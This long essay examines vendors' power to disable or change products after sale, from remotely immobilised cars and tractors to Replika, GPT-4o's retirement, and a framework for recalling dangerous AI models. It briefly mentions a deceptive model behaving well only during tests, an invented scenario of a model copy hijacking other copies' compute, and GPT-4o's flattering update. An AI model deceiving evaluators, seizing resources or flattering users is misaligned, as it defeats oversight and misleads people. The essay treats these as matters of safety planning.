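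The CFPB alleged in its press release on the lawsuit that the auto loan servicer USASF had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times, including about 1,500 times after promising not to, and had wrongly sounded the warning more than 71,000 times. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sues Auto Loan Servicer for UDAAP Violations* (2023) reported that USASF admitted disabling cars in at least 5,200 cases where the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay. USASF blamed programming, system and human errors. The devices worked, and signing the commands would not have prevented these errors, just as it would not have prevented CrowdStrike's faulty file from doing damage. A vendor that closes a hosted model's accounts for non-payment or suspected misuse could make the same mistakes if its records were wrong.

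The CFPB sued USASF in August 2023. According to the CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC*, the company then went bankrupt and never answered the complaint, and in November 2024 the court ordered a $10 million penalty and $32.6 million in relief for customers. The relief also covered other wrongs, such as double billing for insurance. Customers may recover little from a bankrupt company, and even full payment would come years after a customer missed work or a hospital visit.

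### Companions and chatbots that change overnight

A vendor can also leave a product running but remove what its customers valued most. Luka sells Replika, a chatbot, as an "AI friend", and roughly half its users have made it their romantic partner, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue if it failed to comply. It strengthened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had taken part in it now suggested changing the subject.

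Luka had a reason to protect children, but the Italian order did not cover adults in other countries. In 2025, the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million and found its age checks still deficient, so it is unclear how many children the change protected.

The effects on users are better documented. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts made in January and February 2023 on Replika forums on Reddit, and used software to classify the tone of each. Users wrote 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the change, and 60 positive and 141 negative afterwards. For comparison, the share of negative posts barely moved in the same weeks of 2022, and it fell slightly when a different Replika feature launched in June 2023. After the change, posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, and posts with phrases that suggested mental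 health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts in each period.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* cites this fivefold rise and says the study found causal evidence of harm. But De Freitas and colleagues themselves point out that the Reddit data cannot support a causal claim. The rise starts from only four posts, and the people who were most upset probably posted most. The grief still seems real. The researchers read 100 posts that the software had classed as sad, and found that 65 were explicitly sad and 40 linked the sadness to losing the companion altogether.

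For causal evidence they ran an experiment with 320 users of various AI companions. Each participant imagined that the company had just updated the app. For some, the companion behaved as before; for others, it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Within each group, some participants also learned that they could return to the old version. They then rated how much they would mourn the original companion on a 100-point scale:

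| | No option to return | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turned cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to return helped participants whose companion had turned cold, but they still mourned far more than those whose companion had not changed. Offering the option when nothing had changed made matters slightly worse, perhaps because participants suspected a hidden change. The experiment shows that the imagined update caused the difference in ratings, though people may misjudge how they would feel about a real loss.

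In another experiment, 302 users considered updates that improved the companion. An update that helped it understand language better raised mourning slightly, from 14 to 21, while one that let it love hundreds of other users at the same time raised it to 40. A vendor can therefore upset customers by releasing a technically better model, and may not expect their complaints.

On 24 March 2023, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version. OpenAI made a similar reversal with ChatGPT two years later. On 7 August 2025, it launched GPT-5 and immediately removed GPT-4o, which it had made less flattering that April by reversing an update, from ChatGPT's menu. Some users had organised their work around GPT-4o and others had become attached to it. OpenAI wanted to replace a confusing list of models with one system, and had not presented the removal as a safety measure.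 Within days it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers but not for users of the free service, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future retirement. Software developers with direct access had kept the model throughout.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The 15 days' notice was a fifth of what Nest gave for a home hub. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though given ChatGPT's size this could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Several families had already sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged relatives to kill themselves or had reinforced their delusions, while other people were asking the company to keep the model. OpenAI justified the retirement mainly by low use and the improvements in newer models, so it never had to explain publicly how it would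 weigh some users' attachment to GPT-4o against the safety of others.

### The tractors from Melitopol

Customers in the cases so far had at least some claim to the product they lost, but remote locking has also disabled stolen machines. In spring 2022, Russian troops emptied a dealership that sold John Deere and other farm equipment in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister, puts the haul at 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. Some travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya. When the thieves tried to start the harvesters there, they found that somebody had locked them remotely.

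CNN relied on a local businessman, whose account has some support. DW reported that the dealer, Agrotek-Invest, had described the thefts on Facebook. Väderstad, a Swedish company that made some of the stolen equipment, commented there that a remote lock had stopped the machines from working. The owners used satellite positioning to follow them to the Chechen capital, Grozny, and a nearby village. The lock kept the thieves from using a harvester but did not return it to the dealer. CNN's source said the thieves had found people to try to bypass the protection, and they could still sell the machines for parts.

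Ukraine's supporters enjoyed the story because the lock helped a robbed owner against an invading army. In *About Those Kill-Switched Ukrainian Tractors*, Cory Doctorow (2022), a writer and critic of technology companies, argued that the lock would have worked equally well against a farmer who had bought the harvester honestly. Anyone who could hack Deere, or force it to cooperate, might be able to immobilise farm machinery anywhere. European transport operators later worried about the same risk with Chinese-made buses. For a farmer, the timing of a shutdown could matter as much as its length, since a week without a harvester does little harm in January but can ruin much of the crop at harvest time.

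Consent explains most of the difference between these reactions. A dealer that locks its own stolen harvester is using a security feature, but a manufacturer overrides the owner when it locks a customer's machine. The same remote lock can do both, so a buyer needs to know who can operate it and whether the owner can refuse or reverse the command.

### Deere's repair restrictions

Many farmers already faced an everyday version of this problem. Modern tractors depend on electronic controllers, and Deere makes the only software that can carry out every electronic repair on its machines. Deere previously gave that software only to authorised dealers, according to the FTC's announcement of its 2026 settlement with the company. A farmer could fit a new electronic part but might need a dealer to "pair" it with the tractor before it would work. If the engine's emissions system detected a fault, it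 could sharply reduce the tractor's power ("limp mode"), and only a dealer could restore it.

This is passive control, since Deere only withholds the tool that would restart the machine, but a farmer may find it hard to tell from a remote shutdown during harvest. Deere has defended the restrictions as a way to stop owners from bypassing safety and emissions controls. In their *Amended Complaint*, the FTC and five states accused Deere of restricting independent repair for decades, which they said left farmers wholly reliant on its dealers, caused delays and raised prices.

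Deere had previously signed memorandums with farm groups promising to supply tools and parts. According to 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*, the tools and parts were often unavailable, too expensive or worse than what the dealers had. The memorandums also had few or no means of enforcement.

The FTC and the states settled with Deere on 8 July 2026. The parties submitted the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. It would require Deere to offer owners and independent mechanics the same repair resources as its dealers, on fair and reasonable terms, for ten years. Deere would have to offer them each new tool as soon as more than half of its US dealer locations had it. Owners could clear fault codes, install software and bring a machine out of an emissions shutdown.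 By 31 December 2026, they should also be able to diagnose and reprogram a machine offline.

One item on the list gives owners the ability to disable and reset "any electronic lock, immobilizer, or security-related function" when maintenance or repair requires it. A lock that only dealers could open had protected owners from thieves but also made them dependent on the dealer. The order also provides for a secure check that the person using the software has authority over that particular machine, and Deere may require an independent mechanic to get the owner's consent. Deere can therefore let the rightful owner open the lock without also opening it for thieves such as those in Melitopol.

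The order becomes binding when the judge signs it, and Deere agreed to follow it in the meantime. The FTC's case page still listed the matter as pending in late July. If Deere breaks the order after it takes effect, the court can hold the company in contempt or extend the order's term. The settlement doesn't set a fixed sum that Deere must pay for a violation, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit*.

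In a separate class action, Deere agreed in April 2026 to pay farmers $99 million without admitting wrongdoing, and final approval will probably come only after the new year, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, quotes a news report that the plaintiffs would recover 26% to 53% of what they had been overcharged, well above the usual share in such cases. *John Deere Settlement* (2026), a guide from the farm advocacy group Farm Action, says lawyers could take up to $45 million in fees and $6 million in expenses. That would leave $48 million before administrative costs, or only about $240 each if all of the more than 200,000 estimated class members claimed. Farmers have until 31 December 2026 to file a claim, and those who stay in the class without filing receive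 no money but still give up their legal claims against Deere.

The FTC settlement pays farmers nothing, as Farm Policy News' *FTC Settlement Secures Right to Repair for Farmers* (2026) notes, but it may be worth more than the class-action deal to a farmer whose tractor breaks down next year. Nathan Proctor of the consumer group U.S. PIRG considers it much better than that deal. But few farmers may benefit at first. Deere's repair service had only about a thousand daily users a year after launch, according to a *Wired* report that Tsai quotes.

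### Self-help by software suppliers

*Self-help* is the legal term for enforcing a right without first going to court. American commercial law has long allowed a lender to repossess goods after a default if it can do so without a breach of the peace. Instead of taking equipment, the lender may disable it and leave it in place. Some software suppliers thought they should likewise be able to disable software over a telephone line.

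In October 1990, the cosmetics company Revlon was in a dispute with Logisticon, which had supplied its warehouse software. Revlon thought the software was faulty and withheld $180,000. Logisticon dialled into Revlon's computers at night and disabled the programs. Two of Revlon's main distribution centres stopped work for about three days, and Revlon said this held up deliveries worth some $20 million. Logisticon compared its action to a repossession. Revlon sued, but the companies settled privately, so no court decided in *Revlon v. Logisticon* whether a supplier could do this.

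The comparison with repossession was weak because Revlon disputed the debt and the harm was roughly a hundred times the amount Logisticon said it was owed. A supplier had a stronger position when the contract was clear and the customer had plainly failed to pay. In *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement* (1991), a federal court in Minnesota sided with a supplier that had deactivated the software of farm-equipment dealers who had stopped paying, because the supplier had acted within its contractual rights.

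In 1999, a national body of American legal drafters tried to set general rules by completing the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law for states to adopt. Under UCITA, a supplier could disable software remotely only if the customer had separately agreed to a term allowing it. The supplier then had to give 15 days' notice, explain the alleged breach and name a contact. It still could not proceed if it had reason to know that the shutdown would cause substantial harm to public health or safety, or grave harm to third parties. A supplier that broke these rules was liable for damages.

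Even these limits did not satisfy critics, and in 2002 the drafters changed the model law to ban electronic self-help altogether. By then only Virginia and Maryland had adopted UCITA, and its sponsors stopped promoting it in 2003. It never became general law in the United States, but its notice period and public safety exception remain useful models.

UCITA was more lenient about other ways of ending service. It allowed software to stop automatically at the end of an agreed term, and it let online service providers skip the self-help procedure when cutting off a customer who had seriously broken the contract. A vendor in a payment dispute with a hospital would have faced strict limits on disabling a model installed in the hospital, but much weaker ones on closing the hospital's account for a hosted model. This distinction makes sense if the law is meant to protect the customer's own computers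 from intrusion, but little sense if it is meant to protect patients, who would be equally affected either way.

### Crootof on liability for remote interference

UCITA's drafters were thinking mainly of businesses and their software. *The Internet of Torts* (2019), by the law professor Rebecca Crootof, considers what happens when a company remotely alters or deactivates a household object and someone gets hurt. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages. Crootof's examples include cars, alarm systems and implanted medical devices, which can cause injury just by stopping.

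She argued that contract law and tort law together protect the company. The contract usually limits what the customer can claim. Warranty law developed for goods, so a company that sells an object bundled with a continuing service can argue that warranty law doesn't cover the service. The contract may also include a notice that the company can interfere remotely, and a court may treat this notice as consent, which defeats many tort claims. Someone who sues for negligence or a defective product still has to persuade a judge that the company owed a duty to keep the device running and that its interference caused the injury.

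When the mother in Las Vegas could not start her van, her daughter's condition could have worsened. The lender could then have argued that the loan contract allowed it to disable the van and that it had not caused the illness. Yet a lender that disables thousands of cars can foresee that somebody will need one in an emergency. Crootof proposed reforms to contract and tort law that would make companies liable for more of these foreseeable injuries. Lenders would then have a financial reason to provide an emergency override, or to check before disabling a car.

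Wider liability could leave customers worse off, because a company that must pay for every injury caused by a shutdown may hesitate to disable its product when it discovers a dangerous fault. The law could reduce this problem by making liability depend on why the company interfered. A lender collecting a debt can usually wait for a court, so making it pay for the injuries it causes by acting sooner does little harm. A manufacturer trying to prevent deaths may have to act within hours, so it would be fair to base its liability on whether it responded reasonably to the danger. It could still be liable for carelessness, such as disabling the wrong machines or giving no warning when there was time for one.

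### What carries over to AI models

These cases give AI customers good reason to distrust a broad clause that lets the vendor change or end the service. Such a clause may settle the legal question, but few customers will have read it or been able to negotiate it. UCITA's requirement that customers agree separately to a specific power would give a hospital a clearer choice. Notice would also help, and its length should depend on how long customers need to replace the model. Fifteen days may be plenty for a casual ChatGPT user, but a hospital would have to test a new model on its own records and retrain staff.

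Letting customers return to an earlier version would also work well for other deployed AI. It reduced distress among users of AI companions, and it would give a business time to find out why a new model handles its work differently. The vendor would have to keep the old model available, unless that model is itself dangerous.

The argument from ownership applies less well to hosted models. Gawronski had a copy of his book, and if Amazon had done nothing, it would have stayed on his Kindle at no cost to the company. A customer of a hosted model has no copy, and the vendor must keep paying for computers and staff to run the model. A duty to serve a model indefinitely is therefore much more burdensome than a duty not to interfere with a customer's property. A static deployment is more like a book or a tractor.

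The right to repair has only a partial equivalent for hosted AI models. A farmer with Deere's software can get the same tractor working again, but a hospital that has lost access to a hosted model cannot repair it because the vendor holds the weights. The hospital can keep its own instructions, test cases and records in a form that another model can use, and insist on being able to export any data the vendor holds. The replacement will still make different mistakes, so staff would have to learn again where the model is unreliable.

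The largest difference between these products and a hosted AI model is the risk to people outside the contract. A pirated copy of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* could not injure anyone, nor could a Revolv hub that went on switching lights. With a car or tractor, the owner and people nearby bear most of the physical risk, and carmakers already fix some dangerous faults by remote software update. But a customer could use a hosted model to attack computer systems in another country or to help make a pathogen, and the victims would not have agreed to any terms. The customer's consent therefore cannot settle whether the model should keep running, and offering the customer a refund or a return to the old version would not help the victims.

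## The safety case for being able to recall a model

The safety argument for recall starts with people outside the contract, since they have no way to switch off a model that endangers them:

1. Some of a model's dangers appear only after release.
2. The longer people go on using a dangerous model, the more harm it does.
3. A vendor can often stop or change the model sooner than thousands of customers acting separately.
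4. So a vendor that gives up the ability to recall a model gives up a way of preventing harm.

The argument shows at most that giving up recall would reduce safety, and giving it up could still be worthwhile. The premises are also weaker than they look, because each holds for only some faults.

### Dangers that testing misses

O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons why tests before release cannot find every problem. Testers can try only a small part of what the public will do with a general-purpose model, and some failures occur only when the model is connected to other software or a determined attacker targets it. A deceptive model might also detect a test and behave well until the test ends.

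A model can also become more dangerous after passing its tests. Users may connect it to new tools, or wrap it in software that lets it pursue a goal unattended. The developer may release small updates that get less testing than the original model.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was one of these small updates. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. Users' ratings probably made the flattery worse, since people tend to rate a model more highly when it agrees with them.

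OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it, as one would expect with a model that flatters people. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and it trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, a decision it later admitted was "the wrong call".

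A few people had noticed something before release, but they had no measurement to back them up. A better test would have caught this fault, and OpenAI has since promised one. The first premise still holds in a weaker form, that developers will keep releasing models with dangers they failed to catch. Even with a new test for the last failure, the next one may involve something nobody thought to measure.

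### How much speed helps

The second premise is true of faults that cause harm gradually, but not of those that do all their harm in a single step. More people got bad advice from a model that agreed with them each day the GPT-4o update stayed in use. But once a model has given someone a usable pathogen design, closing the account does not get the design back, and a recall can only stop the next person from obtaining one.

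Other failures happen too fast for people to stop. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. For such failures, they suggest automatic stops like those that shut down nuclear reactors or halt stock trading.

As for the third premise, OpenAI acted quickly by most standards. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, finished on Friday and spent two days watching how people used it. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first, according to a post by Sam Altman quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash,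 explains what went wrong*. An individual user could have stopped using ChatGPT or asked it to be less agreeable, but neither would have protected anyone else.

Even here, OpenAI took longer to notice the fault than to undo it, and with Tesla the gap was much wider. In June 2022, the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), deepened its investigation of crashes involving Autopilot, which steers a Tesla and controls its speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) records that the agency examined 956 crashes and set aside 489 that were unrelated or lacked enough data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. At least 13 fatal crashes appeared to involve foreseeable misuse by the driver.

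Tesla announced a recall of 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023, 18 months after the deeper investigation began. Under American car law, a recall can be a software update that fixes a safety defect, so owners did not have to return their cars or stop using Autopilot. Figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) show that Tesla had fixed 90% of the cars by its report for the first quarter of 2024, and 98.8% by the end of 2025. The repairs would presumably have taken much longer if two million owners had needed to visit a dealer.

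But Tesla's fast update channel did not shorten the 18 months before the recall. Fast updates help only after somebody has found the fault and decided to act, and a company may be slow to decide that its own product is defective.

Customers may also notice a fault before the vendor does. O'Brien and colleagues describe the cord Toyota installed along its production line, which any worker could pull to stop the line. A hospital whose model starts giving wrong doses should be able to stop its own copy without waiting for the vendor. The third premise therefore supports giving the vendor an off switch but not removing the customer's.

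### Reaching every product without curing the fault

Tesla's update had reached nearly every car, but that did not make Autopilot safe. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists five changes in the update. Tesla enlarged the warnings on some models and moved them higher on the screen. It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on and when they approached traffic lights and similar controls off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost access to Autopilot for a week.

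The fifth change addressed the risk that a driver who nudged the wheel could accidentally switch off the automatic steering while the cruise control kept the car moving. Tesla added a setting that turned both off together, so that the car slowed noticeably and the driver realised it was no longer steering. On cars already on the road, this setting was off until the driver turned it on in a menu. Drivers could also turn it off, even while driving.

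NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot fix on 25 April 2024. By 6 May it had counted 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, including all three types of crash from the original investigation. When its testers covered the driver-facing camera, they found no difference in when warnings began between the old and new software. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* reported that Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies automated driving, accused Tesla of doing as little as it could get away with.

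The 20 crashes do not prove that the update failed, because it may have prevented others. Finding out would require comparing crashes per mile with and without the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage needed to do this but does not appear to have published a conclusion.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, can reach its cars even more reliably than Tesla can because it owns them. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 vehicles, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. Some had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and then set off again too early. Every affected car already had the new software when Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) with NHTSA.

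Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). If so, a later change by Waymo may have worked better than the original fix.

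Remote updates sometimes fix a fault. In early 2022 Tesla sent out new software to stop cars from slowing down unexpectedly. NHTSA had 300 reports of the problem when it opened an investigation that year, but received only 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, according to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026). Some owners had probably stopped complaining, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The agency closed the investigation, which covered 695,000 cars, in July 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

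OpenAI had an easier task than either carmaker because it already had an earlier version of GPT-4o without the new fault. Restoring that version for everyone removed the fault, although the families who later sued OpenAI alleged that GPT-4o had other serious faults.

### Restricting a product that nobody can fix yet

A vendor that cannot yet fix a fault can still keep its product out of situations where it fails. In spring 2026, Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. By 20 April, it had tightened the weather limits and updated the maps on every affected car, though NHTSA recorded that the permanent remedy was still in development.

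In May, Waymo stopped freeway rides because its cars could enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed. NHTSA noted in its acknowledgement of the recall that Waymo again had no permanent fix. Waymo's June recall report described more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Service resumed later in the year.

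On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The DMV said the incursions had continued despite the earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective steps (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). The order applied only in California, contrary to that article's headline. Waymo chose to extend the pause to its other freeway markets of Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Rides on city streets continued everywhere.

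The pause protects freeway construction workers even though the cars may still fail to recognise a closed lane. It also leaves most of the service running, which makes it easier to impose than a complete shutdown. However, a company has an interest in lifting a restriction before the fix is proven. This time, the DMV will not reopen California's freeways to Waymo until the company shows that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

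A restriction can itself reduce safety. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and if that is true on freeways, sending its riders back to human-driven cars will cause some injuries. But the figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, so it may not hold for freeways, and an average is weak evidence about the danger to a road worker in a closed lane. Anyone deciding whether to recall an AI model has the same problem, because what replaces the model could be worse.

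### The deployment-corrections framework

O'Brien and colleagues wrote their proposal for developers who need to make such decisions quickly. They borrowed its four stages from the way companies respond to cyberattacks. The proposal is a plan, not a record of what any company had done, and its three example incidents are invented.

In the first stage, preparation, a developer works out how its model could cause a catastrophe, picks warning signs and decides who may act on them. For biological weapons, one sign would be evidence that somebody had used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless microbe that takes the same skills to design. The developer would then call an emergency meeting and move everyone except safety-critical customers to the previous generation of the model.

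The developer and its safety-critical customers agree on a fallback, and the contract says that the developer may restrict or withdraw the model. The contract should also exempt emergency restrictions and withdrawals from any guarantee of constant service, because the developer might otherwise feel pressure to restore a dangerous model early.

The next step is monitoring, in which the developer keeps testing the model after release, scans prompts and answers for signs of danger, and collects reports from users, researchers and the press. Staff separate real incidents from false alarms and harmless activity, such as a security test the company arranged, and pass the serious cases to someone with authority to act.

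In the execution stage, the developer first contains the danger and then repairs its cause. If a user is designing a pathogen, closing the account contains that incident, but the developer still has to retrain or filter the model so that it does not help others do the same. Measures range from limits on individual users to a full shutdown. The developer also informs the authorities, warns other companies whose models may share the fault, and helps safety-critical customers switch to their fallbacks.

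The developer begins recovery by deciding whether to return the model to service. It tests the repair, ideally with outsiders, and sets an extremely high bar for redeploying any model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. It tells customers what happened and considers refunds. Finally, it works out why its earlier tests missed the problem.

One of the invented incidents shows why somebody has to decide beforehand who may shut a model down. A model with internet access starts giving users irrelevant answers. To get more computing power, a copy working on an antiviral drug is hijacking requests meant for other copies. When users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic rule cuts off everyone except a small group of essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that there has been a hack. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep,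 so the team leader shuts the model down under the existing plan.

Keeping essential customers connected protects them from an outage but not from a fault in the model itself. In this story, they keep their access when everyone else loses it, and about 15% of their requests still produce irrelevant answers, which the security team uses to diagnose the problem. A hospital on the approved list would have been depending on a compromised model during those hours, and might have been safer losing access straight away with the other customers.

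Later practice matches parts of the plan. OpenAI monitored the GPT-4o update, contained the damage with a new system prompt, restored the old version, and published a review of what went wrong. OpenAI was weakest on preparation, because it had set no threshold for flattery that would block or reverse a launch. It has since promised to treat personality and other behaviour as possible reasons to stop a release. The DMV's conditions for Waymo resemble the independent approval that O'Brien and colleagues suggest before a withdrawn model returns.

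Neither company was dealing with a catastrophe, and OpenAI could restore an older model without interrupting ChatGPT. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if it had to close a service that supplied much of its revenue and ran in thousands of hospitals. The developer would lose money and break its customers' products, and less cautious rivals could take those customers.

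### A worked example

Some invented numbers help to show when the ability to recall a model is worth having. Suppose a model has a 5% chance each year of developing a serious flaw, which costs the public $10 million for every day it continues. Customers acting separately would take 60 days to deal with it, while the vendor could do so in 2. The ability to recall then saves, on average,

5% × $10 million × (60 − 2) = $29 million a year.

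The ability to recall a model also creates a risk of wrongful cut-offs through error, theft of the vendor's keys or a bad order. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a wrongful cut-off lasting 18 days. The harm would depend on how much customers lose each day without the model.

| Customers' loss per day | Expected yearly cost of wrongful cut-offs | Yearly balance after the $29 million saving |
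|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1.8 million | $27.2 million gain |
| $100 million | $36 million | $7 million loss |
| $50 million, because a fallback halves the $100 million | $18 million | $11 million gain |

The risk of a flaw and the vendor's speed are the same in all three rows, so the results differ only because of how much customers depend on the model. Recall stops being worthwhile when a day without the model costs more than about $81 million. A good fallback can make recall worthwhile again without any change to the model or the switch.

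The saving also depends heavily on how quickly customers could fix the flaw themselves and how well the vendor's update works. If customers could remove the flaw themselves in 10 days, the vendor's help would be worth only $4 million a year. If the vendor's update reached everyone after two days but stopped only half the harm, as may happen with a hurried fix, the saving would fall to $14.5 million, which is less than wrongful cut-offs would cost even with the fallback.

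The calculation also assumes that customers keep a working model during a justified recall, for instance because the vendor goes back to an older version. In the second row, customers lose $100 million for every day without the model, while the flaw costs the public $10 million a day. A full shutdown would do ten times as much damage as the flaw it stopped. For a flaw of that size, the vendor would do better to restrict the model or roll it back.

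O'Brien and colleagues are concerned with much larger harms, including disasters that kill millions of people. If a prompt withdrawal could prevent a $1 trillion disaster with a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, recall would be worth an additional $100 million a year, which would outweigh everything in the table. But nobody knows the real probability, and supporters of recall can always get a higher figure by assuming a bigger disaster. Defenders of the customer can do the same by assuming a cut-off during a war or an epidemic.

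The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. The $29 million might go to companies around the world that would otherwise have suffered cyberattacks, while a wrongful cut-off harms patients whose hospital lost its model, even if the total is positive.

The vendor decides whether to recall a model but bears only part of the harm from recalling it or leaving it running. It may recall a profitable model too rarely if victims cannot sue it, and may cut customers off too readily if its contracts bar their claims. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool the losses from withdrawing a model, much as shipowners insure one another. This would make vendors less reluctant to recall models, but it would not help customers such as hospitals unless the pool also paid them.

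### False alarms

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms. A model might handle a million conversations a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A monitor that catches nine in ten of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest will raise about 1,009 alarms, and only 9 will be real. O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff who see this every day may start to ignore alarms. If each alarm triggered a shutdown, the model would hardly ever run.

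One proposal is to require stronger evidence for more severe responses. Weak evidence would be enough to filter an answer, since a mistake would only briefly annoy one user. A shutdown should need much stronger evidence, unless the possible harm is both severe and quick.

Even careful people will sometimes stop a safe model, so it matters how fast they can reverse the decision. In the worked example, shortening a wrongful cut-off from 18 days to one would reduce its expected cost from $36 million a year to $2 million, a bigger improvement than the fallback achieved. Customers should therefore care as much about how quickly they can get a model back as about how quickly the vendor can stop it, which is where the debate about recall concentrates.

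Drug companies already work this way to some extent. O'Brien and colleagues note that several COVID-19 vaccine trials paused when a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the vaccine was the cause. An independent safety board investigated and recommended whether to resume. AstraZeneca also needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. Requiring that many approvals protects participants from a hasty restart, but a similar process for AI could turn a brief false alarm into a long outage for a hospital that relies on the model.

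### Essential services

O'Brien and colleagues accept that shutting down a model could cost lives in some industries. To prevent this, they rely mainly on fallbacks, which they want developers to require by contract. They also concede that a customer may sign such a contract and then neglect its fallback. A hospital that has not used paper records for five years may be unable to go back to them.

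For some uses, no fallback is good enough. The paper's example is the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, where limiting the model's role from the start would be wiser than planning for its withdrawal. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital whose patients would die within an hour of losing a particular model. The hospital has probably made itself too dependent on that model, because a power cut or a software bug could stop it as easily as the vendor could.

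Still, essential customers such as hospitals weaken the case for an immediate and complete recall. The vendor could give them extra time when the danger comes from other users, for example people using the model to design pathogens. A hospital that uses it to summarise records does not pose that danger. But the vendor should not give extra time when the model's answers have become unreliable. To tell these cases apart, it has to know what each customer uses the model for.

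### Careless release

Developers may test less carefully if they believe they can always withdraw a model later. O'Brien and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal. Competition already encourages companies to play down risks so that they can release sooner, and being able to recall a model gives them another excuse. The evidence from 2023 was mixed, with some developers delaying models for safety tests and others rushing them to market.

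The GPT-4o update is consistent with the worry that easy recall makes vendors less careful about releases, but does not confirm it. OpenAI released the update despite its testers' doubts and considered it too minor to announce. The company has not said that the ease of reversing the update affected its decision, and it might have made the same mistake with a model it could not recall.

The ability to undo a release can make it reasonable to release something sooner, as Zittrain pointed out about products in legal disputes. A company that tries out a new tone of voice on a few users learns things it could not learn in a laboratory, and can reverse the change if they dislike it. This reasoning fails for a model that might give somebody a workable pathogen design, because the vendor cannot undo that. A developer should therefore judge such dangers as though it had no power of recall, and release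 the model only if its tests and safeguards are good enough on their own.

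## Service cut-offs under sanctions

A vendor that cuts off a customer under sanctions uses the same controls as in a safety recall, but it acts because of who the customer is. By early December 2026, no clear case of a customer losing access to an AI model because of sanctions had become public. The best evidence comes from email and office software, which customers use through the same kind of hosted account.

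### From a listing to a closed account

In the United States, a sanction usually reaches a software customer in five steps:

1. The president issues an order under an emergency-powers law, and the government adds a person, company or institution to a list kept by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury.
2. The listing freezes the target's property in American hands and makes it unlawful for American companies to deal with the target.
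3. The vendor compares its customers with the list. Checking names is not enough, because the rules also cover companies that listed persons own half or more of.
4. The vendor looks for a licence, which is official permission for something the sanctions would otherwise forbid.
5. If it finds none, it closes the account, or tells the organisation that holds the account to remove the listed user.

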